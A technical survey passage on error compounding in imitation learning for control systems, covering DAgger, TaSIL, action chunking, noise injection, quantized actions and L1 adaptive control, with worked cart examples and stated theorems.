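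The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. After the first mistake, the machine may be in a state the expert never visited, and the policy may incur the maximum cost at every remaining step. This adds at most $T$ to the total cost, so the expected extra cost is at most $T^2\epsilon$.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth. In one example, a program extends a sequence, using its own last answer as input. If it errs 1% of the time on correct inputs, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 1 if someone corrected its input every time.

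Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Supervised learning on expert demonstrations produces a first policy. That policy then controls the machine while the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action. The algorithm adds these pairs to the earlier data, fits a new policy to all the data, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy does not fill the data with irrelevant states.

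DAgger helps because $\epsilon$ now refers to states that the learner itself visits. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most $c$ to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^\star)+c\,T\epsilon .$$

To prove this, Ross and colleagues compare a sequence of hybrid controllers that run the learned policy for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Consecutive controllers differ in a single action, so adding one step of the learned policy raises the expected total cost by at most $c$ times the probability of a mistake at that step. The bound is linear in $T$ only if the expert recovers quickly. If it cannot recover, $c$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The cart's expert does recover quickly. If cost is distance from the mark, one wrong push of 0.1 adds $0.1+0.05+0.025+\dots=0.2$ to the total cost.

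After roughly on the order of $T$ rounds, at least one of the policies has an error on the states it visits that is close to the lowest any single policy could achieve on all the data. The guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Pfrommer and colleagues note that the guarantee is weaker for a loss that is merely convex and does not cover the non-convex losses they study.

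A person who labels states for DAgger also has to give quick commands to a machine that does not carry them out. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) consider this impractical in many settings.

*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) applies this idea to a controller that stabilises a plasma while observing only part of the plasma's state. Errors can grow exponentially under behaviour cloning, but they grow at most polynomially if the loss is small on the learner's own runs. The proof also needs a regularity condition on the controller, because the loss averages the policy error over space while the plasma's response depends on the largest error at any point.

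### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues examine when a learner can do without the interactive expert. In their easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy, so enough data drives $\epsilon$ to zero and behaviour cloning works. In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent that policy, so some error always remains, and the learner reaches some states that the expert never visits. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can query the expert further.

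Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these two the Goldilocks regime. The error again has a floor, but the learner visits no state more than $R$ times as often as the expert does. Behaviour cloning then has an extra cost of at most $\min(RcT\epsilon,\;T^2\epsilon)$. Running the learner in a simulator shows which states it will visit, and its training loss can then be corrected for the difference. They call these methods ALICE and prove, under varying assumptions, that they remove the factor $R$ without new labels.

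Spencer and colleagues use the example of a car that learns to brake from a human driver. If the policy can see its own previous action, it learns that a driver who is braking nearly always keeps braking. If it then brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Other researchers had attributed this to a confusion of cause and effect. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner observes every relevant variable in those experiments, so the error comes from limited data or a restricted policy family. They also found that standard simulated benchmarks fell in the easy regime, where plain behaviour cloning did very well. Success on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a method can handle accumulating errors.

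The ratio $R$ is an awkward measure for machines with continuous motion because it can be large even when the policy stays close to the expert. Suppose the cart's demonstrations start uniformly between −1 and 1 and record ten states each. A policy with a constant error of 0.1 never strays more than 0.2 from the expert's path, but its states cluster around 0.2 while the expert's cluster around 0. $R$ is therefore at least 146, and it roughly doubles with every further step, because the stability that limits the cart's deviation also makes the two sets of states overlap less.

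Counting mistakes fails too, because this policy's action is never exactly right, so $\epsilon$ equals 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves more generally that a learner can use $n$ noiseless examples to fit a function with bounded slope to within about $1/n$, but in the worst case has zero probability of matching the function exactly at a new point.

### Policy error as a push on the expert's loop

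TaSIL measures error by distance instead. With $\Delta(x)=\hat\pi(x)-\pi^\star(x)$ for the policy error, the learned policy's loop is the expert's loop with an added input:

$$x_{t+1}=f\big(x_t,\ \pi^\star(x_t)+\Delta(x_t)\big).$$

If the expert's loop is incrementally input-to-state stable, it has a stability gain $\gamma$, a function that converts the size of the largest input error into a limit on the deviation. With $G$ for the largest gap along one run, $\hat x_t$ for the learner's states and $x^\star_t$ for the expert's,

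$$G\le\gamma\Big(\max_t\|\Delta(\hat x_t)\|\Big).$$

For the cart, $\gamma(d)=2d$. The difficulty is that the right-hand side contains errors at the learner's states, where there is no data. Pfrommer and colleagues expand them around the expert's states:

$$\|\Delta(\hat x_t)\|\le\|\Delta(x^\star_t)\|+\|\partial_x\Delta(x^\star_t)\|\,G+O(G^2).$$

The argument is now circular. The gap is small if the policy error is small near the expert's path, but the size of the gap determines how far from the path we must check the error.

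The cart shows when the circle closes. Let the policy error be $a+bx$, with $b\ge0$, and start at the mark, where the expert stays put. The demonstration reveals $a$ and nothing about $b$. The two inequalities combine into $G\le 2(a+bG)$, so

$$G\le\frac{2a}{1-2b}\qquad\text{if } b<\tfrac12 .$$

With $a=0.01$, the cart settles at 0.02 if $b=0$ and at 0.2 if $b=0.45$. If $b=0.6$, its distance from the mark eventually grows by about 10% per step. All three policies have the same behaviour cloning loss on that demonstration.

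Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned policy's path and the expert's path stays below $\varepsilon$ if the two policies differ by at most $\gamma^{-1}(\varepsilon)$ everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's path, provided the stability property covers errors of that size. The machine cannot leave this region because every error before its first exit would be too small to push it out.

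Matching derivatives is a way to control the error throughout the tube with data from its centre. Suppose $\gamma(d)$ is proportional to $d^{\nu}$, so that the permitted error $\gamma^{-1}(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/\nu}$. If the learned policy matches the expert's action and its first $p$ derivatives on the path, the remaining mismatch at distance $\varepsilon$ is of order $\varepsilon^{p+1}$. For small $\varepsilon$ this fits within the limit when

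$$p+1>\frac1\nu .$$

If the gain falls faster than linearly for small errors ($\nu>1$), behaviour cloning is enough. A linear gain, as in the cart or any exponentially stable loop, calls for first derivatives, and a square-root gain calls for second derivatives too. The training loss for a run from $\xi$ is

$$L_p(\xi)=\frac1{p+1}\sum_{j=0}^{p}\max_t\big\|\partial_x^{\,j}\Delta(x^\star_t)\big\| .$$

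When the expert belongs to the policy family, the number of demonstrations needed for a gap of $\varepsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$ scales, up to logarithmic factors, as $\varepsilon^{-1/\nu}/\delta$. Halving the permitted gap takes twice as many demonstrations if the gain is linear, eight times as many if it is a cube root, and 1.4 times if it is quadratic. These rates are useful for comparing experts but not for choosing how many demonstrations to collect, because the proof includes a constant known only to be below a million.

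The method also needs more information from the expert than a demonstration provides. If the expert is a program, a computer can differentiate it or query it at points slightly off the path. A human demonstrator cannot report how sharply they would have steered if they had been a centimetre further left.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the thresholds on an artificial system with ten state variables and an adjustable gain $\gamma(d)=5d^{\nu}$, with $\nu$ between 0.05 and 3. In theory, the thresholds for matching zero, one and two derivatives are $\nu=1$, $1/2$ and $1/3$. Performance began to deteriorate around those values in tests with ten random seeds and 50 runs per seed. The system has the kind of gain that the theorem assumes, so the experiment checks the mathematics more than its relevance to real machines.

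The second experiment, in 2022, used walking and running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with runs of 300 steps and five seeds. It compared behaviour cloning, DAgger and DART, an earlier method that perturbs the expert during demonstrations. Behaviour cloning with first derivatives nearly matched or exceeded standard DAgger and DART in every environment, and adding derivatives improved all three methods on the difficult tasks. In the easy swimming task, only standard DAgger fell short at first, because its early policies collected poor data. The method evidently can work despite some violation of the smoothness assumption, which did not hold here because the experts were neural networks whose slopes jump from one region to the next.

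### Exponential growth on a stable machine

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that error can grow exponentially even in systems that are stable with or without the expert, which shows why information beyond ordinary demonstrations matters. In the main theorem, the expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner may use any algorithm, including one that knows the task's cost function, but the theorem restricts the kind of policy the algorithm can produce.

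| Machine without a controller | Learned policy | Guaranteed worst case over $T$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Smooth, without memory; any randomness is the same in every state | Error grows at least like $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling |
| Stable | Smooth on average, without memory; randomness may vary with the state, within a mild condition | Error grows exponentially, or falls more slowly with extra data than the error on expert states |
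| Possibly unstable | Any policy, including one with memory | Error grows at least like $2^T$, up to a ceiling, if the state has enough dimensions |

For $T=100$, the factor $1.05^T$ is about 131. These are worst cases, in that every such algorithm fails on some machine in the family but not on every one.

The proof rests on two machines that look identical in the demonstrations. With one convenient choice of numbers, each has a state $(y,z)$ and moves according to

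$$\begin{aligned}
\text{machine 1:}\quad & y'=1.4y+0.6z+u_1, && z'=-0.6y+0.2z+u_2,\\
\text{machine 2:}\quad & y'=-0.9y+0.6z+u_1, && z'=0.2z+u_2 .
\end{aligned}$$

Without control input, both machines come to rest. In machine 1, $y$ would grow by itself, but its coupling with $z$ prevents this. All demonstrations near the origin start with $y=0$. In these demonstrations, both experts apply $u_1=-0.6z$, which keeps $y$ at zero while $z$ shrinks by a factor of five per step.

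A learner that copies this action removes the coupling that made machine 1 stable. Its response to $y$ is not yet fixed, so let $u_1=ky-0.6z$ for some constant $k$. Then $y$ is multiplied at each step by $1.4+k$ on machine 1 and by $-0.9+k$ on machine 2. These factors differ by 2.3, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. Choosing $k=-0.25$ makes the larger of their magnitudes as small as possible, and the factors are then 1.15 and −1.15. With this choice, an error of 0.01 in $y$ grows to 0.66 after 30 steps. In the full construction, such an error comes from a separate region of the state space, where the expert's rule is hard to learn exactly.

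Doing nothing would be safe on both machines, but it would not imitate the expert. In simulations of the construction, a cloned policy performed worse as training went on, even as its loss on unseen expert data fell. Purely random inputs outperformed every learned policy in the long run because the stable machine damps their effects.

This complicates the division between policy error and model error, because the learner fails when it does not know which machine it is controlling. If it knew the dynamics, it could consider only policies that stabilise them, and the exponential growth would disappear. TaSIL avoids the growth because it uses the derivative of the expert's action with respect to $y$, which is −1.4 on machine 1 and 0.9 on machine 2, so the learner can tell the machines apart.

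A policy with memory can also escape. In a one-variable version with an unknown sign, it can infer the sign from the first two states and cancel the motion from then on. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* describes this as essentially adaptive control, which DRIP uses only for model error and disturbances.

If the demonstrations are well spread and their density is smooth enough, the error of behaviour cloning grows at most linearly in $T$, even when the system is unstable without the expert.

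### Acting without looking

Zhang and colleagues prove that two common practices in robot learning prevent exponential growth of the error. One is action chunking, in which the policy predicts the next $\ell$ inputs from the current state and the machine carries them all out before the next state measurement. For a machine that is stable without feedback, their theorem bounds the trajectory error by a constant times the error on expert states, regardless of the run's length. The chunk must exceed a minimum length, which grows only with the logarithm of the stability and slope constants.

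Suppose the learner controls machine 1 but has settled on machine 2 and its expert, which fit the same demonstrations. If it takes a new measurement at every step, it applies $0.9y-0.6z$, and $y$ grows by a factor of 2.3 each step. If it uses chunks, it plans as if it were controlling machine 2, where one correction brings $y$ to zero, so it plans no further response to $y$. On machine 1, that correction has the wrong sign. The deviation rises to about 3.1 times its original size, then shrinks because machine 1 is itself stable. At the end of a 20-step chunk, $y$ is 0.38 times its starting value. With 14-step chunks, $y$ still grows by 4% per chunk, but 15 steps are enough for it to shrink.

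The policy never learns the right correction here, and chunking helps by making it apply its wrong correction less often. The theorem therefore requires the learned policy to stabilise some model, but that model need not resemble the real machine.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool. The policies were trained on 100 demonstrations by a deterministic expert and received the full state, so the usual explanation, that chunks compensate for missing information, does not apply. The number of actions the arm executed before measuring again mattered far more than the number the policy predicted. Executing slightly longer sequences greatly improved the success rate. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, chunking severely hurt performance.

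### Noise during the demonstrations

For unstable machines, no choice of algorithm or policy avoids the worst case, so the data must change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's inputs in some demonstrations. They apply the noisy input to the machine but record the action the expert intended, then train on these runs together with clean ones.

This works because a policy error reaches the state through the input, as the noise does. Let $B_s$ describe how the input at step $s$ moves the state, and let $A_{s+1:t}$ describe how the expert's loop carries a small deviation from step $s+1$ to step $t$. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction spreads the states around the expert's path with covariance approximately

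$$\sigma^2\sum_{s<t}A_{s+1:t}\,B_sB_s^{\top}A_{s+1:t}^{\top}.$$

The data therefore spread furthest in the directions where input errors grow most. To achieve a small imitation error on such data, the learned policy must match the expert's derivatives in those directions. TaSIL also requires this match, but here the expert only has to act. Policy errors have little effect in directions that the noise barely reaches.

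When half the runs are clean and half are noisy, the theorem bounds the trajectory error by a constant times $T/\sigma^2$ times the imitation error on the mixed data. The trajectory error is a sum of squared distances, with each step's contribution capped at 1. The theorem assumes that the expert stabilises the machine and that the dynamics and both policies are smooth. The clean runs matter because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear machine. Zhang and colleagues construct two experts that a learner can distinguish from one clean run, but is very likely to confuse if it has only noisy runs, which leaves an error of order $\sigma^4$.

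In the MuJoCo experiments, noise injection performed on par with DAgger and DART, although it collects all its data at once. On the simulated humanoid, the iterative methods sometimes did worse because poor early policies or badly shaped noise spoiled their data. On HalfCheetah, noise of up to about 0.4 per motor, on a scale from −1 to 1, still improved performance if the intended actions were recorded, but recording the noisy actions instead ruined performance. The share of noise-free runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

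Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation does not require querying the expert repeatedly. This is compatible with the hard regime of Spencer and colleagues, in which the policy family cannot represent the expert and the expert's data never change. Deliberate noise changes the data, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues is useful only if the learner can fit those data well. They acknowledge that such noise may be unacceptable on a real machine doing delicate work.

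### Stabilising layers and rounded actions

Many robot arms already meet the condition for chunking because the learned policy outputs a desired position for the gripper, and a fast conventional controller drives the motors to move it there. Zhang and colleagues credit this point to Adam Block and colleagues, whose *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2024) combines a learned policy that chooses a path with low-level controllers that stabilise the machine around it.

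For the cart, a low-level rule $u=0.5(r-x)$ changes the motion to $x'=0.5x+0.5r$, where the learned policy supplies the target $r$. An error of 0.1 in $r$ displaces the cart by at most 0.1, regardless of the chunk's length. The same error in the raw input $u$ would move it by 2 during a 20-step chunk. A feedback layer under the policy can therefore limit the effects of policy error as well as disturbances, so its benefit is not confined to the uncertainty part of the DRIP bound.

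A further source of policy error is rounding. Robot policies built like language models choose each action from a finite list, so even a perfectly trained one differs slightly from the expert. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that this error grows at most polynomially if the machine is stable and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense. For an expert with random actions, the extra cost is at most of order

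$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}+T^2\epsilon_q ,$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the family and $\epsilon_q$ is the average rounding error. More demonstrations shrink only the first term.

Equal bins keep similar actions together, but a learned list of actions can assign very different outputs to neighbouring states even when its average error on the expert's data is equally small. Cao and Xie construct a stable machine and a smooth expert for which such a list causes a large cost at every step, even with unlimited data.

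Cao and Xie also propose a remedy that does not require smoothness. The computer runs the policy on a learned model of the machine, starting from the real initial state, and the machine executes the resulting inputs without further measurement. This reduces the rounding term to order $T\epsilon_q$, which matches their lower bound. The method treats the whole run as one chunk, so it depends on the machine's own stability and on the model being accurate over many steps. They suggest applying it over shorter stretches.

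### The same machine and the same starts

All these theorems assume that the learned policy runs on the machine that produced the demonstrations, from the same distribution of starting states. Several allow random motion, but the randomness must have the same distribution in training and in use. Under these conditions, only policy-induced shift can occur, as in the policy part of the DRIP bound. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan note that TaSIL's training includes no safety requirements.

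A change in the machine alters the effect of policy error, because the stability gain depends on both the machine and the expert. On the true system $x'=1.2x+u$, the expert's loop has a factor of 0.7 and the cart's gain rises from 2 to 3.33, so the same constant error of 0.1 displaces the cart by 0.33 instead of 0.2. The largest tolerable slope $b$ of the policy error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so a policy with $b=0.4$ is stable on the nominal model but unstable on the real cart.

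Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, allow both the dynamics and the starting distribution to change arbitrarily. But the learner needs recordings of the same expert in the new environment, which may show states without actions, and the policy must be free to stop.

The SeqRejectron algorithm first collects every policy in a finite family that agrees with the labelled demonstrations. It picks one to control the machine and a small group of others as validators. The machine stops when a validator would choose a different action from the controlling policy. The algorithm uses recordings from the new environment to choose validators that are likely to disagree with the controlling policy before that policy departs from the expert.

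The straight-line, levelling-off and drop-to-zero rules all fit the cart demonstrations but disagree at 3. With these rules as validators, a cart starting at 3 would stop before its first move. A cart starting at 0.8 on a changed floor would run for as long as it stayed within the familiar range.

Goel and colleagues prove that such a policy rarely stops in the training environment, and that in the new environment its cost before it stops is only slightly higher than the expert's. With $n$ runs of each kind, both the stopping rate and the excess cost shrink like $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the size of the policy family. The length of a run matters only through $|\Pi|$ and the total cost the run can incur. The constants are large enough that, for $\log|\Pi|=100$ and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 15 million runs of each kind to bring both errors below 0.1, with cost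 measured relative to its maximum.

For policies with random actions, which normally differ slightly, the algorithm adds up the differences between their action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a limit.

The guarantee does not include any cost after the stop. That works for a car that can pull over, the example Goel and colleagues give, but a drone in a gust needs another controller to take over.

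## Proofs about disturbances and model error

If training succeeds completely, the learned policy gives the expert's input in every state, and the gap between learner and expert is zero on the machine that produced the demonstrations. With a heavier payload or in a steady wind, even this policy drifts from the expert's nominal path, and more demonstrations do not correct the drift.

### A perfect copy on the wrong machine

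When the floor's slope pushes the cart by 0.1 per step, the cart settles at 0.2 under a policy that copies the expert perfectly. More demonstrations on the nominal model would only repeat the rule $u=-0.5x$, which the policy already follows. If the expert did not react to the slope, its cart would also settle at 0.2, and demonstrations on the sloping floor would repeat the same rule.

New data would help if the expert reacted to the slope by adding −0.1 to every input. But a policy that depends only on position could learn this reaction for just one slope, because it gives only one input at each position. At the mark, the correct input is −0.1 on this floor and 0 on a level one.

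Contraction limits the drift but does not remove it. Suppose that the nominal model contracts at rate $\lambda$ under the expert, and that an unknown force of size at most $\Delta$ acts on the real machine. Without noise, and from the same starting state, the distance $e$ between the real and nominal paths satisfies

$$\frac{de}{dt}\le-\lambda e+\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e\le\frac{\Delta}{\lambda}.$$

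The number of demonstrations does not appear in this limit. If the force can grow with the state, up to $\Delta\sqrt{1+\|x\|^2}$, the limit becomes $\Delta(1+R)/(\lambda-\Delta)$, where $R$ is the nominal path's greatest distance from the origin. When $\Delta$ reaches $\lambda$, there is no limit, and the machine's state may diverge like that of the cart with $x'=1.6x+u$.

A designer can cancel the unknown force so that the machine stays near its training data, as L1-DRAC does. The designer can also extend the training data to cover states the force may push the machine into, as in tube-based imitation.

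### How L1-DRAC estimates a force

L1-DRAC extends L1 adaptive control, which engineers have flown on real aircraft. Its three parts are a predictor, an adaptation law and a filter.

The predictor is a copy of the nominal model that runs alongside the machine. Let $X$ be the measured state, $\hat X$ the predicted state and $\hat\Lambda$ the current estimate of the unknown force. The input $U$ is everything the machine receives, namely the learned policy's output plus the correction. As before, $f$ and $g$ are the known parts of the motion. In the form that Aboudonia and Hovakimyan use with a learned policy, the prediction follows

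$$\frac{d\hat X}{dt}=f(t,X)+g(t)\,U+\hat\Lambda-\lambda_s(\hat X-X).$$

The last term pulls the prediction towards the measurement at a rate $\lambda_s$.

Every $T_s$ seconds, the adaptation law turns the prediction error into a new estimate. Gahlawat and colleagues use

$$\hat\Lambda=-\frac{\lambda_s}{e^{\lambda_sT_s}-1}\,(\hat X-X).$$

When $T_s$ is short, the fraction is close to $1/T_s$, so the estimate is roughly the prediction error divided by the time over which it built up. With a constant force and no noise, the estimate settles after one period at $e^{-\lambda_sT_s}$ times the true force. In *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026) set $\lambda_s=100$ and $T_s=0.001$ for a simulated robot, so the estimate settles at 90% of the true force. Sampling ten times as often would raise this to 99%. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan include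 an extra factor of $e^{\lambda_sT_s}$ in the law, but at these settings it only raises the estimate from 90% to 91% of the true force.

The correction is a weighted average of past estimates with its sign reversed:

$$U_{L_1}(t)=-\omega\int_0^t e^{-\omega(t-\nu)}\,\hat\Lambda^{\parallel}(\nu)\,d\nu .$$

Here $\hat\Lambda^{\parallel}$ is the part of the estimate that the inputs can counteract. The equation is a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and smooths out fast ones. The correction responds faster when the bandwidth $\omega$ is larger. At $\omega=50$ per second, the value used in the same simulations, the correction covers 63% of a sudden change in the estimate after 20 milliseconds and 95% after 60.

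A designer therefore chooses three numbers, $\omega$, $T_s$ and $\lambda_s$. The layer needs no training data, only a measurement of the state.

### Steady pushes and random ones

The cart shows why the filter is necessary. Define the residual as the movement that the nominal model does not explain,

$$r=x'-(x+u),$$

and consider the simplest possible adaptive layer, which subtracts the last residual from the next input. If the floor pushes the cart by 0.1 at every step, every residual is 0.1 and the correction cancels the push exactly. A cart that starts at the mark moves to 0.1 before the first correction, then to 0.05 and 0.025, and the lasting offset of 0.2 never develops.

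When pushes are random, the last residual does not help predict the next push. Suppose a single push moves the cart from the mark to 0.1. The expert alone would bring it to 0.05, while the expert plus the correction would bring it to −0.05, which is just as far from the mark. The long-run spread under random pushes with standard deviation 0.1 is therefore 0.115 with or without the correction.

The result depends on how quickly the expert works. Let $a$ be the fraction of the distance that remains after each step, which has been 0.5 so far, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the pushes. The long-run variance is

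$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}\ \text{ without the correction},\qquad \frac{2\sigma^2}{1+a}\ \text{ with it}.$$

For $a=0.2$, the expert alone would leave the cart at 0.02 after the push, but the correction moves it to −0.08 and raises the spread from 0.102 to 0.129. For $a=0.9$, the expert alone removes little of the push, so the correction helps and reduces the spread from 0.229 to 0.103. The two formulas give the same spread at $a=0.5$.

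A filter replaces the last residual with a running average, updated at each step to $1-\alpha$ times its old value plus $\alpha$ times the new residual. The table compares several values of $\alpha$. Its last column covers model error that grows with the state, and gives the value that $m$ must stay below for the expert with $a=0.5$ to bring the cart back on the true system $x'=mx+u$.

| Correction | Spread, $a=0.2$ | Spread, $a=0.5$ | Spread, $a=0.9$ | Residuals needed to cancel 90% of a steady push | Limit on $m$ |
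|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.229 | never | 1.50 |
| Average, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.103 | 0.113 | 0.171 | 22 | 1.55 |
| Average, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Last residual in full | 0.129 | 0.115 | 0.103 | 1 | 2.00 |

For the fast expert, heavy averaging removes almost all the harm that the correction does under random pushes. But it also slows the response to real changes and gives little protection against model error. With $m=1.6$, the cart diverges under $\alpha=0.1$ but recovers under $\alpha=0.5$. The L1-DRAC theorem similarly requires a minimum bandwidth that depends on how strong the unknown forces may be.

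Averaging is also the only way the layer distinguishes model error from random disturbances. Each residual contains both, and the steady part remains after averaging while the random part mostly cancels out.

### Forces that the input cannot cancel

A matched force acts through the same channels as the control input, so an opposite input would cancel it. An unmatched force acts in directions that the input does not reach. L1-DRAC separates them by writing the unknown force as

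$$\Lambda_\mu=g\,\Lambda_\mu^{\parallel}+g^{\perp}\Lambda_\mu^{\perp},$$

where the columns of $g^{\perp}$ span the directions at right angles to those of $g$. The adaptation law estimates both parts, but the filter receives only the matched one.

For example, suppose the cart now has a motor and stands on a conveyor belt. Let $p$ be its position relative to the floor and $v$ its speed relative to the belt:

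$$\frac{dp}{dt}=v+d,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=u+m .$$

A headwind contributes to the matched disturbance $m$, because the motor can push back equally hard. The belt's speed $d$ is unmatched, because the motor changes the position only by first changing $v$. Under the rule $u=-p-2v$, with $m$ fully cancelled, the cart comes to rest relative to the floor at $p=2d$, so a belt speed of 0.1 causes an offset of 0.2. A different rule could hold the cart at $p=0$ by driving against the belt at $v=-0.1$, but no input can keep both the position and the speed at their nominal values of zero.

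A sideways gust on an ordinary quadcopter is also an unmatched disturbance, because the rotors push only along the drone's body-vertical axis. The drone must tilt before it can resist the gust.

The unmatched part is left to the machine's own contraction. Gahlawat and colleagues therefore require

$$\lambda>\Delta_g^{\perp}\,\max\{\Delta_\mu^{\perp},\,L_\mu^{\perp}\},$$

where $\Delta_g^{\perp}$ bounds the size of $g^{\perp}$, $\Delta_\mu^{\perp}$ limits the unmatched force relative to $\sqrt{1+\|x\|^2}$, and $L_\mu^{\perp}$ limits how fast that force changes with the state. Under this condition, the noise-free machine still contracts when only unmatched forces act on it.

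Under the earlier limit, the allowed drift grows sharply as the condition comes close to failing. Suppose $\lambda=1$, $\Delta_g^{\perp}=1$ and the nominal path stays at the origin. Once the layer has cancelled the matched part, an unmatched strength of 0.1 allows a drift of 0.11, a strength of 0.5 allows 1, and a strength of 0.9 allows 9. No choice of bandwidth or sampling period reduces these figures.

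### The guarantee

The theorem places growth conditions on the unknown force $\Lambda_\mu$ and on the unknown strength $\Lambda_\sigma$ of the random kicks:

$$\|\Lambda_\mu(t,x)\|^2\le\Delta_\mu^2\,(1+\|x\|^2),\qquad \|\Lambda_\sigma(t,x)\|^2\le\Delta_\sigma^2\,(1+\|x\|^2)^{1/2}.$$

At a distance of 100 from the origin, the force may thus reach about $100\,\Delta_\mu$, but the kicks only $10\,\Delta_\sigma$. The theorem also limits how abruptly both may change. It requires numerical values for the constants, which someone has to obtain from physics or tests, but the designer doesn't need a formula for the force or the kicks, or samples of the machine's state distribution.

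The proof compares the real machine with the idealised reference controller, which has exact knowledge of the forces and kicks but must still act through the filter. One radius, $\varrho_r$, limits the distance between this ideal system and the nominal one. Another, $\varrho_a$, limits the distance between the real machine and the ideal system, and so measures the cost of having to estimate. By the triangle inequality,

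$$W_{2p}(\mathbb X_t,\mathbb X^\star_t)<\varrho_r+\varrho_a\qquad\text{for all } t\le T .$$

Here $\mathbb X_t$ is the distribution of the real machine's state, $\mathbb X^\star_t$ is its distribution under the nominal model, and $2p$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance. The ambiguity set consists of all distributions within this radius of $\mathbb X^\star_t$. The radius is available before the machine runs, and a smaller one applies later, once the effect of the difference in starting states has faded.

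The designer chooses the radii first, then a large enough bandwidth, then a short enough sampling period. Suitable radii exist under the assumptions because the noise terms grow at most like $\varrho_r^{3/2}$, while the margin that has to cover them grows like $\varrho_r^2$. The condition on $\Lambda_\sigma$ is stricter because, if the noise could grow in proportion to the state, the noise terms would also grow like $\varrho_r^2$ and suitable radii might not exist.

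Noise also makes it less effective to raise the filter bandwidth $\omega$ or shorten the sampling period $T_s$. Without noise, the part of the bandwidth condition that the filter controls shrinks like $1/\omega$, and the corresponding sampling term shrinks like $T_s$. With noise, they shrink only like $1/\sqrt\omega$ and $\sqrt{T_s}$, so reducing both terms tenfold takes 100 times the bandwidth and 100 times the sampling rate.

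Another part of the radius remains at any bandwidth. Gahlawat and colleagues assume that the real and nominal machines experience independent noise, since no two machines meet the same gusts. If two identical carts on a level floor receive independent random pushes, they have the same long-run distribution, so the Wasserstein distance between their distributions is zero. But the typical distance between the two carts is $\sqrt2\times0.115=0.163$, and the proof bounds this larger quantity.

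The theorem also bounds the distance between the real and nominal states in individual runs. At any given time, this distance exceeds $e\,\varrho(p)$ with probability less than $\delta$, where $e$ is now Euler's number, $\varrho=\varrho_r+\varrho_a$ and $p=\log\sqrt{1/\delta}$. This follows from applying Markov's inequality to a high moment, which gives a tighter bound than second moments when $\delta$ is very small. At $\delta=10^{-10}$, the growth factor is about 133, whereas second moments alone would give 100,000.

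However, like the total imitation gap, this probability and the ambiguity sets apply to each moment separately. If a machine had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit at each of 1,000 moments, it would exceed the limit at least once in 63% of runs.

### Policy error leaves no residual

A constant policy error of 0.1 on a level floor also leaves the cart at 0.2. But the predictor uses the input that the cart receives, error included, so it predicts every movement correctly. The residual and the correction are therefore both zero, and the cart stays at 0.2.

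This follows from the structure of L1-DRAC, whose added layer makes the real machine behave like the nominal model under the learned policy, whatever that policy is. The layer can even increase the error. If a policy error of 0.1 and an opposite slope cancel out, removing the effect of the slope leaves the cart 0.2 from the mark.

TaSIL has the opposite limitation. Its loss covers only the expert's nominal paths, so a policy with zero loss still settles at 0.2 on the sloping floor. Gahlawat and colleagues conclude in the DRIP paper that neither method alone covers all the sources of shift, and the cart example supports this.

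An adaptive layer can still make a flawed policy work if the flaw is harmless on the nominal model, as with the cart that started at 3.

One could also measure the residual against the expert's behaviour, as $x'-0.5x$. It would then include both the policy error and the slope, so a single correction could remove both. But the computer would need the expert's response to every state the machine reaches, and with those responses it could run the expert directly.

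### Tubes around a planned path

Model predictive control takes a different approach from either layer. At each step, a computer plans a sequence of inputs over the near future with the nominal model, applies the first input, and plans again from the new state. Robust tube versions add a guarantee against disturbances of limited size. The planner chooses a nominal path $z$ with inputs $v$, and the machine receives

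$$u=v+K(x-z),$$

where the feedback gain $K$ pulls it back towards the planned path. For the cart with $K=-0.5$ and pushes of at most 0.1, the deviation $e=x-z$ follows $e'=0.5e+w$ with $|w|\le0.1$. It never exceeds $0.1/(1-0.5)=0.2$ if it starts within that range. This band around the path is the tube. If the planner keeps the path at least 0.2 away from every wall, the cart cannot hit one.

Model error can be treated the same way, as an additional disturbance. On the true system $x'=1.2x+u$, the extra movement is $0.2x$, which is at most 0.2 while the cart stays between −1 and 1. The combined limit on the disturbance becomes 0.3, and the tube widens to 0.6. The designer must ensure that the whole tube fits between −1 and 1, because the limit does not hold outside that range.

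Andrea Tagliabue and Jonathan How use a tube controller as the expert for imitation learning. The tube contains the states that disturbances can push the machine into, so the learner can sample extra training states from it and label each with $v+K(x-z)$, without solving a new planning problem. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan note that this kind of augmentation works with both behaviour cloning and DAgger.

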